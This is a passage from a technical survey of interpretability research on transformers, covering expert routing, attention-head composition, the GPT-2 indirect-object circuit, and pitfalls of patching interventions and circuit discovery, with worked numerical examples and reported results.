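and otherwise the derivative is zero. Suppose the outputs are single numbers and a higher output would lower the loss. Two selected experts with equal weights return 1 and 3, so the layer's output is 2. Training lowers the first expert's score and raises the second's. A third expert would have returned 10, but the router didn't select it, so the model never computed that output and the third score gets no signal from the loss.

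Load balancing can bring a neglected expert into use, but it depends only on the scores and each expert's load, not on what an expert would have done for a particular token. The routing can therefore settle at a point where no small change in the scores helps but a different set of experts would, and such a point need not be a Nash equilibrium.

Yoon and colleagues then tested whether a router could learn to choose some of the better routes. They retrained only the last layer's router, less than 0.001% of the model's parameters, to favour sampled routes that had lowered the loss. On two sets of competition problems, Qwen3 and gpt-oss-20b became slightly more likely to solve a problem within a given number of attempts. The researchers call the shifts small and treat them as evidence that some of the errors come from routing rather than from what the experts can do.

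The routing itself improved only a little. On the same solutions as before, the retrained router chose the best route for 1.9% of fragile tokens, up from 0.6% but still below chance. Its average probability for the next token fell from 37.5% to 35.0%, although the comparison isn't exact because retraining also changed which tokens counted as fragile.

### Training a router to follow tasks

Wang and colleagues conclude that routing won't match human categories unless training explicitly asks for it. Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, did ask for it, in a very simple setting. Each of their tasks was one kind of fact, such as which country a place is in, with 200 pairs of names and five sentence patterns. For every token $x$, they fixed in advance an expert $e_x$ for the task it belonged to, and added to the usual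 loss

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \log p_{x,e_x}$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens and $p_{x,e_x}$ is the probability that the router gives to that expert. The term is low when the router sends each token to the expert for its task.

With 20 tasks and 7 experts, the ordinary loss spread each task over several experts, with or without load balancing. Adding the task term made the router send each task mostly to one expert. This clearer routing did not reduce accuracy, which was 91.2% with the task term, 90.1% with load balancing and 89.6% with neither. The task term gave the highest accuracy in 14 of 16 combinations of tasks and experts, usually by one or two percentage points.

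Nandakumar and colleagues also prove that a single-layer transformer can solve such tasks with one expert for each task. An expert needs at most one neuron for each position in its sentence patterns and one for each fact, so five patterns of up to ten words and 200 facts require at most 250 neurons. The proof constructs the weights directly, so it shows that this arrangement is possible but not that training will produce it. In their experiments, training without the extra term did not produce it.

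It's unclear how far this extends to real language models. The largest model in these experiments had one layer and nine experts, and each sentence belonged to exactly one task. In ordinary text, many tokens don't belong to any one task or domain, and Falke and colleagues got their worst results when they forced the routing of every token to depend on its language. A practical version would probably have to leave such tokens to a learned router, as their reference router did.

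A task term also makes it harder to tell whether the choice of expert is useful. The term rewards the router for matching the label even if the experts never come to differ, much as the extra terms for agents rewarded signalling even if it didn't help. A model with just one expert scored between 86.3% and 88.8% on these tasks, so most of the accuracy didn't depend on routing. Sending sentences about countries to another task's expert, with everything else unchanged, would show whether the experts had divided the facts between them.

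## Roles that analysts assign inside dense transformers

In a dense transformer, analysts have to find the paths they label, whereas in an expert layer the designer has already built them. Much of this work uses GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. "Head 9.6" means head 6 in layer 9, with both counts starting at zero.

### Three ways for one head to affect another

Elhage and colleagues combine a head's four matrices into two. $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ determines how strongly one position attends to another, and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ turns what the head takes from a position into what it adds to the stream. An earlier head's output can enter a later head in three places:

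- **Key composition.** The output lies in the stream at some earlier position and affects whether the later head attends to that position.
- **Query composition.** The output lies at the current position and affects where the later head looks.
- **Value composition.** The later head takes up the output and passes it on to another position.

Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, can work by key or query composition. If a text contains "cat sat" and later "cat" again, an induction head raises the probability of "sat". Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, describe two mechanisms that earlier researchers found in small two-layer models. The first uses key composition:

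1. At "sat", a previous-token head attends to the position before it and writes "cat" into the stream.
2. At the second "cat", the induction head looks for a position that carries the mark "cat" and finds "sat".
3. It copies "sat" from there into the prediction.

The second uses query composition:

1. At the second "cat", a duplicate-token head finds the first "cat" and writes that word's position into the stream.
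2. The induction head uses this position to look for the one just after it, which holds "sat".
3. It copies "sat" into the prediction.

Both mechanisms lead to the same prediction, and analysts call the second head an induction head in either case because the label describes behaviour. But the earlier head sends a word in the first mechanism and a position in the second, so analysts can't tell from the label which one the induction head received.

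### The composition score

The composition score measures how well the directions one head writes match those another reads. It uses only the weights. Let $W$ be the earlier head's $W_{OV}$, and let $R$ be the matrix through which the later head reads: $W_{QK}$ for key composition, $W_{QK}^\top$ for query composition and $W_{OV}$ for value composition. The score is

$$C = \frac{\|RW\|}{\|R\|\,\|W\|}$$

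where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It always lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose the stream has only two numbers. The earlier head doubles the first number and adds the result to the second, and the later head reads the second number and multiplies it by 3:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad RW = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 6 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

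The score is $6/(3 \times 2) = 1$. If the later head read only the first number, $RW$ would contain only zeros and the score would be 0. If it read the sum of the two numbers, the score would be 0.71.

A score should be compared with the value expected by chance. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Richard Wang proves that if one head's directions are rotated at random relative to the other's, the average of $C^2$ is exactly $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the stream. In the example, $d = 2$, so the score of 0.71 is at chance. In GPT-2 small, $d = 768$, so chance is a $C^2$ of 0.0013, or a $C$ of about 0.036.

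The score measures how much two heads concentrate on the same few directions, which isn't the same as how much information passes between them. Multiplying $W$ by a millionth doesn't change the score, so a head that writes almost nothing can score as high as one that dominates the stream. The score also doesn't depend on what the heads receive. If the first number in the example is always zero in practice, the earlier head writes nothing, but the score is still 1. And if both matrices pass on everything unchanged, the later head receives all that the earlier one writes, yet $C^2$ is $1/d$.

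### The circuit for indirect objects

Researchers can also start from a behaviour and look for the heads responsible. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Kevin Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They proposed that the model detects the repeated name, excludes it and outputs the other name. They assigned the following roles to the heads involved.

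| Label | Proposed role |
|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | Detect that "John" has occurred before |
| Induction heads | Do the same by another mechanism |
| S-inhibition heads | Attend to the second "John" and change the name movers' queries so that they attend less to "John" |
| Name movers | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | Write in the opposite direction and so lower the model's confidence |
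| Backup name movers | Take over if the researchers disable the name movers |

The "S" stands for the subject, John. The researchers found it easiest to work backward from the model's output. One test of the name movers converts a head's output into scores for words and checks whether the top-scoring word is the one the head attended to. When Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick ran this test for *Talking Heads*, name mover 9.9 passed every time and the inhibition heads never did.

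Some of these labels are stronger claims than others. "Name mover" mostly describes something an analyst can observe, since the head attends to a name and outputs it. "S-inhibition" identifies a receiver and an effect but doesn't specify the message. The heads could be conveying "avoid John", "avoid the first name" or "avoid the word at position 2", all of which have the same result in the example. The researchers also suggest that negative name movers help the model hedge, which lowers its loss when it's wrong. This is a claim about functional content because it would explain why training kept these heads, but the researchers present it as speculation.

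### Messages with one or two dimensions

Merullo and colleagues looked for the inhibition message in the weights. They first computed ordinary composition scores, but head pairs known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. This can happen when a message uses only a small part of what a head reads and writes. Suppose two heads in GPT-2 small each use 64 directions equally, with one direction in common and the rest at right angles. A message along the shared direction arrives intact, but $C^2$ is only $\frac{1}{64} \times \frac{1}{64} \approx 0.00024$, about a fifth of the chance level.

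They therefore split each head's matrix into 64 components by singular value decomposition:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{i} s_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each component measures how much of its input lies along the direction $v_i$, multiplies this by $s_i$, and writes the result along the direction $u_i$. A composition score was then computed for each component.

The analysis of query composition covered the four inhibition heads and name mover 9.9. One component stood out in each inhibition head, and the one in head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the average of that head's components. Two components of duplicate-token head 3.0 stood out in their value composition scores with the inhibition heads. No component stood out in the analysis of key composition between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5.

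The content of the messages may explain the difference. A single number can indicate which of two names to avoid, but a previous-token head has to convey which of about 50,000 possible tokens came before, and one or two numbers are unlikely to be enough for that. However, the key-composition result comes from a single pair of heads, so it is weak evidence about key composition in general.

A component can score highly without the model using it, so Merullo and colleagues intervened on these components. They measured inhibition as the name mover's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John", which gives 1 if it attends only to "Mary" and −1 if it attends only to "John". Removing the best-scoring component from one inhibition head generally reduced the measure by 7–14%, although removing it from head 7.3 alone had little effect. When they kept only the best-scoring component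 in each inhibition head, the average fell from about 0.7 to 0.3. When they kept only each head's largest component (the one with the highest $s_i$), it fell to 0.04. The components with the best composition scores therefore mattered far more than the largest ones, but more than half of the inhibition still depended on other components.

A further experiment tested what the message is about, using 100 sentences in which the repeated name came first and 100 in which it came second. The researchers replaced the output of head 8.10 with a vector on the line of its best-scoring component. Moving this vector one way along the line made the name mover avoid the first name, and moving it the other way made it avoid the second, whether or not that was the right name to avoid. The vector contained no information about John or Mary, so the name mover was responding to a signal about order. Intervening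 on random heads or other components didn't have this effect.

Changing attention doesn't necessarily change the answer, so the researchers transferred the inhibition signals between nearly identical sentences. This reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 97.5% on average and switched its answer in 35% of cases. The two figures are consistent because a model whose average preference is close to zero will still favour the original name in many sentences. On the same two measures, a vector that other researchers had optimized directly for this task reached 111.5% and 45.1%, and their baseline reached −8% and 0%.

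The same signals affected a task with more than two candidates. Each prompt listed several objects, then all but one of them in a different order, and the model had to name the missing one. Merullo and colleagues varied the best components of three inhibition heads together, which gave them a three-dimensional space of possible messages. Different regions of this space made the name mover attend to different positions in the list. With about nine or ten objects, the regions became small and began to break up. The researchers suggest that this crowding partly explains why the model does worse on longer lists.

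When the experimenters set the components to a region that matched the right answer, accuracy rose from 64% to 86% with three objects and to about 51% with eight. This shows that the later parts of the network would have made good use of a better message. It doesn't show that the model could have found the answer, because the experimenters used the correct position to choose the message.

The component with the highest composition score isn't always important for the task being studied. For name mover 9.9, the highest-scoring component from any earlier head belongs to head 8.3, which isn't an inhibition head. Removing it changed the inhibition measure by less than 0.01. Head 8.3 seems to attend to words that could plausibly come next. For example, it gives "book" much more attention after "I am reading the" than after "I am eating the". Adding a large multiple of its signal raised the name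 mover's attention to those words only from 9% to 12% on average, and not in every example. The connection may matter more in other kinds of text, but the weights alone don't show whether it does.

### A map of the connections that weights permit

Kevin Wang and Merullo began with heads whose behaviour they wanted to explain. Richard Wang's map, a single-author preprint from August 2026, scores every pair of components in seven models without first choosing a behaviour. It gives each of the 9,504 ordered pairs of heads in GPT-2 small one score for each of three types of composition, or 28,512 scores in total. Richard Wang counts a pair as far from chance if its $C^2$ is at least two standard deviations from $1/d$.

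| GPT-2 small | Above chance | Below chance |
|---|---|---|
| Key composition | 55% | 34% |
| Query composition | 61% | 27% |
| Value composition | 25% | 65% |

Averaged over the three types of composition, 70–89% of head pairs have scores far from chance, depending on the model. In untrained models, only 2–3% are far above or below chance. Scores above and below chance also develop at different times. In Pythia-160m, 61% of the key-composition scores were above chance after 1,000 training steps and almost none were below. By the end of training, 27% were below.

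These figures show that training doesn't orient heads at random, but not that most heads send each other messages. For instance, many heads may have similar input directions because they read the same common features of the text, rather than because a particular sender shaped them. A score below chance also isn't evidence that heads don't communicate, as the example with 64 directions shows.

To select connections, Wang compares each score with those of other trained pairs that have the same type of composition and the same distance between layers, rather than counting every score above chance. This leaves 1,051 of the 28,512 scores, or 3.7%. Wang stresses that the map shows only which channels the weights permit, so two connected heads may not communicate on a given input.

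For neurons, the map includes some evidence about activity. GPT-2 small has 2,066 pairs of neurons in which the direction the earlier neuron writes and the direction the later one reads have an absolute cosine of at least 0.5. Random directions would give essentially none. On ordinary text, the activations of these pairs have a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. The activations would be correlated if the earlier neuron drives the later one, but also if both respond to the same feature.

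### Freezing a group of heads

To test the map, Wang used an algorithm that divides the heads into groups with many connections inside each group. It found five groups in GPT-2 small. One of them, with 30 heads, contained all five heads that attended most like induction heads and two of the three name movers.

Wang then measured copying with sequences of 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. A model can't predict the first half, but it can predict the second by copying. The copying score is the average loss on the first half minus the average loss on the second, and GPT-2 small scored 12.4 nats. (A nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms, and each extra nat means that the probability the model gives the right token falls, on average, by a factor of about 2.7.) Wang froze heads by fixing their outputs at an average, so that what they added to the stream no longer depended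 on the text. As controls, Wang froze five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

| Frozen heads in GPT-2 small | Copying removed | Median for random sets | Added loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 5 induction heads | 60.8% | 0.5% | 0.09 nats |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.03 nats |
| The other 24 heads in the group | 13.5% | 5.6% | 0.21 nats |
| The group without its induction heads | 72.9% | 2.8% | 0.31 nats |
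| The whole group of 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 0.51 nats |

Comparing the whole group with random sets is a fairly easy test, because few random sets would include several induction heads. A harder test used only the 25 members that were not among the five heads that behaved most like induction heads. Freezing these 25 removed 72.9% of copying, far more than freezing random sets of the same size did. The algorithm had put them in the group based on weights alone.

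Head 4.11 shows that a composition score can be a poor guide to importance. It has the highest key-composition score with each of the five induction heads, as expected for a previous-token head that marks positions for them. This includes head 5.5, although Merullo and colleagues had found no single component that stood out in the connection between the two heads. Yet freezing 4.11 alone removed only 1.9% of copying. Freezing the other 24 heads removed 13.5%, less than the 36.1% removed by freezing one of the random sets. Freezing all 25 removed far more than the sum of these two effects, which Wang interprets as redundancy, meaning that the heads can partly replace one another.

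Freezing a head removes what it sends to every later component, so the experiment doesn't show that any particular pair of heads on the map communicates. Wang also chose this group because it contained the known induction heads. The weights determined which heads were in the group, but the name "induction" came from how the heads behave.

The evidence from other models is mixed. In GPT-2 medium, freezing the corresponding group removed 93.4% of copying, compared with 2.0% for random sets. The group's five induction heads accounted for only 4.7%. In Pythia-2.8B, the group contained 443 of the 1,024 heads. Random sets with the same number of heads per layer necessarily overlapped with it and removed 90.5%, while sets of equal size from outside the group removed 2.9%. In GPT-Neo, matched random sets removed 97.1%, and Wang doesn't count that model as evidence.

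### Deleting two directions from the stream

Wang also used the map to look for directions that matter for copying throughout a model. The method finds the ten directions that heads and the embedding and output matrices use most, and keeps the two that carry the most information about position relative to information about tokens. Because the Pythia models have no matrix of position vectors, this choice also relies on activations for them. Wang then removed the two directions from the stream before every layer and before the final output.

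| Model | Copying removed | Added loss on ordinary text | Average factor by which the right token's probability falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 1.6 nats | 5 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 3.4 nats | 30 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | 1.3 nats | 4 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% | 8.1 nats | 3,300 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 nats | 16,000 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 nats | 5,400 |

The last column follows from the one before it, since a rise of $x$ nats divides the probability by $e^x$. Deleting two random directions removed at most 3% of copying and added at most 0.2 nats, so the selected directions are clearly important. Wang calls them "induction-critical", but deleting them from the Pythia models damaged nearly everything. A model that gave equal probability to 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats on any text. Even if Pythia-2.8B had predicted ordinary text perfectly beforehand,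 an added 9.7 nats would leave it only slightly better than such a model, and unable to do much of anything, including copying.

As a further check, Wang notes that loss on the first, unrepeated half of the random sequences rose much less than loss on the second half. The first half is a poor test for general damage because no model can predict random tokens. GPT-2 small's loss on it was already 12.6 nats before the deletion, which is worse than uniform guessing.

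The evidence for a specific link to copying is stronger in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 large, where performance on ordinary text fell less, though still considerably. By comparison, freezing the group of 30 heads in GPT-2 small removed slightly more copying and added only 0.51 nats of loss. The two directions are therefore better described as something many functions depend on, including copying, than as the channel for copying.

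### A built workspace and an attributed one

Similar questions arise when researchers describe a whole network as having a shared workspace. The idea comes from a theory of consciousness that Bernard Baars and others developed. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) describes the workspace as a space of fixed capacity through which the brain's modules share information. Attention selects which information enters the workspace, and working memory keeps it there.

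Some researchers build a workspace into the architecture, as in Goyal and colleagues' *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (2021). If a designer gave several modules access to eight shared vectors of 64 numbers each, for example, at most 512 numbers could pass through the workspace at once, whatever the modules learned. According to *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory* (2020), a new module joining an existing workspace would need an internal copy there, a learned attention mechanism, and learned translations between its own code and the others. The paper leaves open how attention should learn which information to let in.

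Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, attribute a workspace to language models that nobody designed to have one in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that their tool, the Jacobian lens, averages an activation's causal effect on later outputs over many contexts to estimate which concepts the activation disposes the model to put into words. The researchers call the resulting set of representations the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, report that it lies in a band of intermediate layers.

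*The Model's Inner Stage* (Goltsev, 2026), a summary on a company blog, lists the properties of the J-space that Anthropic's researchers reported. The model can put the J-space's contents into words and control them. The J-space carries intermediate reasoning steps that the model doesn't write out, and later computations can use its contents in various ways. Removing it impairs flexible reasoning but leaves automatic tasks, such as producing fluent text, intact.

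The two kinds of workspace require different evidence.

| Claim | Built workspace | Attributed workspace |
|---|---|---|
| There is a shared space | The program specifies it | Analysts have to find it among the model's activations |
| Its capacity is limited | The designer sets the limit | Analysts have to measure it |
| Many parts can write to it and read from it | The program specifies which | Analysts have to show which ones do |
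| Its contents affect what the parts do | Experiments have to show it | Experiments have to show it |
| Its contents stand for something | Experiments have to show it | Experiments have to show it |

A workspace built into a network could be useless. Lowe and colleagues, for example, scrambled the messages between agents without affecting the reward. A team that builds a workspace therefore has to show that performance depends on the information passing through it, but doesn't have to argue that the workspace exists.

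Analysts who attribute a workspace to a model mainly have to establish that it exists as a distinct part of the model. All layers already share the residual stream, so the analysts have to show that some of the shared information there has a special status. The lens picks representations by their effect on what the model goes on to output, so we would expect the model to be able to put them into words. This property is less surprising than the reports that the representations also carry unwritten steps of reasoning and that many later computations use them, because the selection method guarantees neither.

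The removal experiment is the most informative of the reported results because it distinguishes flexible reasoning from fluent writing. If the model still writes fluently after the removal, the researchers have not simply broken it, as Wang's deletion may have done to the Pythia models. The experiment would still need a control that removes an equally large and active set of other representations, since flexible reasoning may be more fragile than fluent writing no matter which representations the researchers remove.

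Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges that the neuroscientific model developed by Dehaene, Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux inspired much of the work. Dehaene and Naccache exchanged several rounds of comments with one of the researchers in May and June 2026, and they note that the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions. This let specialists ask for evidence that the researchers might not have thought to collect. But the criteria for a workspace and the evidence for one therefore developed partly together, so a test on another model with the criteria fixed in advance would be stronger evidence.

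## How testing a given channel differs from testing an inferred one

To test whether a message matters, an experimenter picks a message, replaces it, compares the result with a control and draws a conclusion. When two agents have a built-in message channel, the message is already a variable in the program. The experimenter replaces its symbol with one from another round and checks whether the receiver acts differently. As a control, the experimenter repeats the round with the original symbol, because the receiver may choose partly at random. Lowe and colleagues ran a version of this test throughout training by scrambling the messages.

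To test for a channel between two attention heads in GPT-2 small, the analyst first has to decide which head's output to replace, at which token, and whether to replace all of it or only some directions. Richard Wang's map scores 28,512 possible connections between heads, and there are infinitely many directions to choose from. If an analyst tests 1,000 candidate channels that do nothing, and each has a 1% chance of passing, about ten will pass. A second test on new sentences will remove nearly all of those, but it won't remove a candidate that passes for the wrong reason every time.

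The control matters more when the analyst has selected the candidate. A common control removes a random set of components of the same size. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that removing the components shared by a task's circuits does more damage than removing a random set. But the circuits for unrelated tasks consist largely of the same MLPs, so the damage doesn't show that the components do anything specific to the task. A better control would also measure the damage to other tasks.

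The choice of examples can also affect the result. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that variants of one task can give circuits that share few connections and don't reproduce the model's behaviour well on each other's examples.

### What to put in the message's place

The replacement can be zero, an average, or the value from another input. Suppose a component writes 9 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 11 when it is plural, and a later component favours "are" if the value is above 10.

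- **Zero.** The model now favours "is" for every sentence. This shows that the later component needs something from the earlier one, but it may only need the part that never changes.
- **The average, 10.** This keeps the constant part and removes the difference between singular and plural. However, the component never writes 10 in normal operation, so the later component may respond in a way it otherwise wouldn't.
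- **The value from another input.** Putting 9 in place of 11 changes "are" to "is". If the two sentences differ only in number, the value conveys number or something that goes with it. If the other sentence is a random one, the swap only shows that some difference between the sentences matters.

If the component wrote 11 for every sentence, replacing its output with zero would change the answer for plural subjects, but replacing it with its value from another input would never change the answer, because that value would also be 11. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports this kind of disagreement in its experiments on language models, where zeroing and resampling (using values from other inputs) "disagree completely about the same neurons".

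Having a built-in channel doesn't solve this problem. In an earlier example, a particle in a graph network received forces of 1, 2 and −1 as the messages 6, 7 and 4, and subtracted 15 from their sum. If an experimenter sets the first message to zero, the particle computes a force of −4, although the other two forces add up to 1. The message for "no force" is actually 5, which the experimenter can only learn by studying the code. With a fixed set of symbols, by contrast, the experimenter knows in advance which messages are possible.

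### A direction that only seems to matter

A component's output usually contains several kinds of information, so analysts often replace only the part that lies along one direction. If $h$ is the current vector, $h_s$ is the vector from another input, and $v$ is a direction of length 1, the new vector is

$$h' = h + (v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h)\,v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this operation, called subspace patching, can make a component seem to pass on information that it doesn't. Their example is a small network that outputs its own input, $x$. It can be described as a component that holds two numbers, $(x, 0)$, and a bypass that carries $x$ to the output. Nothing uses the component's first number, and the output layer adds twice the second, which is always zero.

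Suppose the input is 1 and the analyst takes replacement values from a run in which it was 5.

| What the analyst replaces | Pair in the component | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The first number | (5, 0) | 1 |
| The second number | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Both numbers | (5, 0) | 1 |
| The part along the diagonal | (3, 2) | 5 |

The diagonal is the direction $v = (0.71, 0.71)$. The two pairs have projections of 0.71 and 3.54 on it. Multiplying the difference, 2.83, by $v$ gives (2, 2), which the analyst adds to (1, 0). The output is then $1 + 2 \times 2 = 5$, as if the component had passed on the other input.

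Makelov and colleagues call the first number's direction disconnected because the number differs between the two inputs but has no effect. They call the second number's direction dormant because the number could have an effect but never varies. The diagonal combines the first number's variation with the second number's influence. It also produces the pair (3, 2), which never occurs when the network runs normally.

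They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, in the indirect-object task with two names. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the heads that signal which name to avoid and the name movers, but it contributes little to the task. This MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on its output.

The researchers used distributed alignment search to find one direction in the MLP and one in the residual stream after layer 8. This method adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it changes the model's answer as intended. The table shows how much patching reduced the model's preference for the right name and how often it switched the answer. A reduction of more than 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

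| What they replaced | Reduction in preference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| All of the MLP's activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| The trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The trained direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, keeping only what the name movers' queries read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

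The researchers got the MLP result on test sentences with new names, objects and templates, so it wasn't due to luck with particular sentences. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components.

The search worked better in the residual stream because, at the last token, everything that earlier layers contribute has to pass through it, so no signal can bypass the patch. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching at such bottlenecks. Analysts can make their tests of an attributed channel safer by using a channel that the architecture guarantees.

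### The reply from the method's developers

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They describe the small network as computing $x - x + x$. The pair $(x, 0)$ has equal projections on the two diagonals of the plane, which contribute $x$ and $-x$ to the output, while the bypass contributes another $x$. One can say, with equal mathematical justification, that the diagonals cancel and the bypass carries the signal, or that one diagonal carries the signal and the other cancels the bypass.

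Makelov and colleagues had acknowledged this about the small network. They argue that in a real model, the second description would mean mixing an MLP's activations with those of the residual stream, although heads and MLPs seem to have different functions. They also think strong signals are unlikely to cancel almost exactly in every MLP between two communicating components.

Wu and colleagues also try to show that the test for illusions rejects genuine directions. The test is to remove the disconnected part of a direction and check whether patching still works. They treat the bypass and the pair as one layer of three numbers and apply the test to the bypass, which both sides consider genuine. Patching along the bypass changes the output from 1 to 5, but with the disconnected part removed, patching gives only 1.8.

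This result depends on the length of the vector. The vector left after the removal has a length of 0.45, but the patching formula requires a length of 1. Rescaling it brings the output back to 5, although Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger. The misleading diagonal also gives 5 after rescaling, so in this layer the test can't distinguish it from the bypass. If the bypass counts as a separate component, the test works, because the diagonal is then reduced to the dormant direction, and patching along that direction does nothing. The test therefore depends on where the analyst draws the boundaries between components.

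The two groups also disagree about the evidence from GPT-2. Wu and colleagues regard switching 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. They point out that the other measure, the fall in the model's preference for the right name, can be high when behaviour hardly changes. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference has fallen by about 50%. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components usually share a signal, so a component that accounts for half the preference is important even if it can't switch the answer alone.

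In their own search, Wu and colleagues switched about 70% of answers by intervening on the residual stream after layer 8, and 4% by intervening on the MLP. Both groups therefore conclude that the stream carries the signal and that this MLP contributes little. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trace the dispute to different goals. A direction that reliably changes the output is enough for predicting and controlling a model. But a label such as "sender" describes what a component does without intervention, so a pathway that only the intervention activates doesn't support that label.

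### Components that fill in for one another

Subspace patching can make an unused component look important. Self-repair can cause the opposite error, in which an important component looks unused. Makelov and colleagues cite McGrath and colleagues (2023), who found that removing a component from a language model can activate later, normally inactive components that partly compensate for the loss.

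Suppose a head adds 3 to the score of the right answer and a backup head adds nothing. When an analyst removes the first head, the backup adds 2, so the score falls by only 1. If the analyst holds the backup at its original output, the score falls by 3. The drop of 1 measures how much the model depends on the head, and the drop of 3 measures how much the head was contributing. An analyst who reports only the smaller drop may conclude that the head sends almost nothing.

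Redundancy can also hide a component's contribution, even when no component reacts to the removal. If two heads each add 3 to the right answer's lead and a lead of 2 is enough, removing either head leaves the answer unchanged. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) distinguishes such parallel mechanisms from compensation after an intervention. Removing both heads at once would reveal the redundancy, but the number of pairs to try grows quickly with the number of heads.

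A receiver with a built-in channel can also compensate, since it may rely on its own observation when a message looks implausible. The experimenter can check this by hiding the observation or holding it fixed, because the program lists the receiver's few inputs. By comparison, if a head in layer 2 of GPT-2 small is removed, 108 heads in later layers could compensate, as could the MLPs.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

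Even without misleading directions or compensation, more than one explanation may fit. Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways, including "$a$ or $b$, but not both" and "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$". These two ways would produce different intermediate results inside the network, so one might expect a test of the internals to show which one the network uses.

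The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers tested it in two ways:

- **Circuit first.** They ran each part of the network on its own and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. There were 85 such circuits. They then assigned a logical operation to each neuron and counted the assignments that matched its activations. A circuit had 536 valid assignments on average.
- **Algorithm first.** They took two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that could stand for their intermediate results. A match counted as perfect if replacing the neurons' values with those from another input always had the effect that the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

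As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. The number of explanations fell as the network had to learn more logical functions at once, up to about four, perhaps because fewer neurons were left over.

These counts include circuits that differ from each other by only one connection, so they overstate how many substantially different explanations there are. They still show that a perfect score doesn't identify the algorithm or its location. Méloux and colleagues add that choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve this problem, since an entirely different explanation may need just one more neuron.

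More recent studies looked for the same problem in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports circuits that differ in structure but have the same function in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of neurons within selected groups and found that alternative circuits were common when a model had low confidence in its answer and less common when confidence was high.

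Sometimes only one candidate passes a strict test. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined the task with two names in GPT-2 small and in five models that differed only in their random starting weights. In each of the five, exactly one pair of the 144 heads passed the test for carrying the relevant variable. In GPT-2 small no pair passed, and the smallest set that did had three heads. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate, so the difference did not show in their behaviour.

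### When the translation can be anything

The swaps that Méloux and colleagues used come from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes the theory as a common language for research on neural networks that should help researchers avoid "just-so" stories. If an algorithm correctly describes a network, changing one of its variables should have the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding part of the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even exact agreement doesn't establish where in the network each variable is represented, unless the theory adds a rule that ties variables to particular parts.

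Since information is often spread over many neurons, analysts first convert a layer's state into new coordinates. They replace some of these coordinates with the values they take on another input, then convert the result back. The conversion, called an alignment map, must be reversible and is usually linear, such as a rotation, though the theory doesn't require linearity.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The theorem makes five assumptions:

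1. The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
2. Different inputs always give different states in every layer.
3. Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough parts, in the right order, to stand for the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

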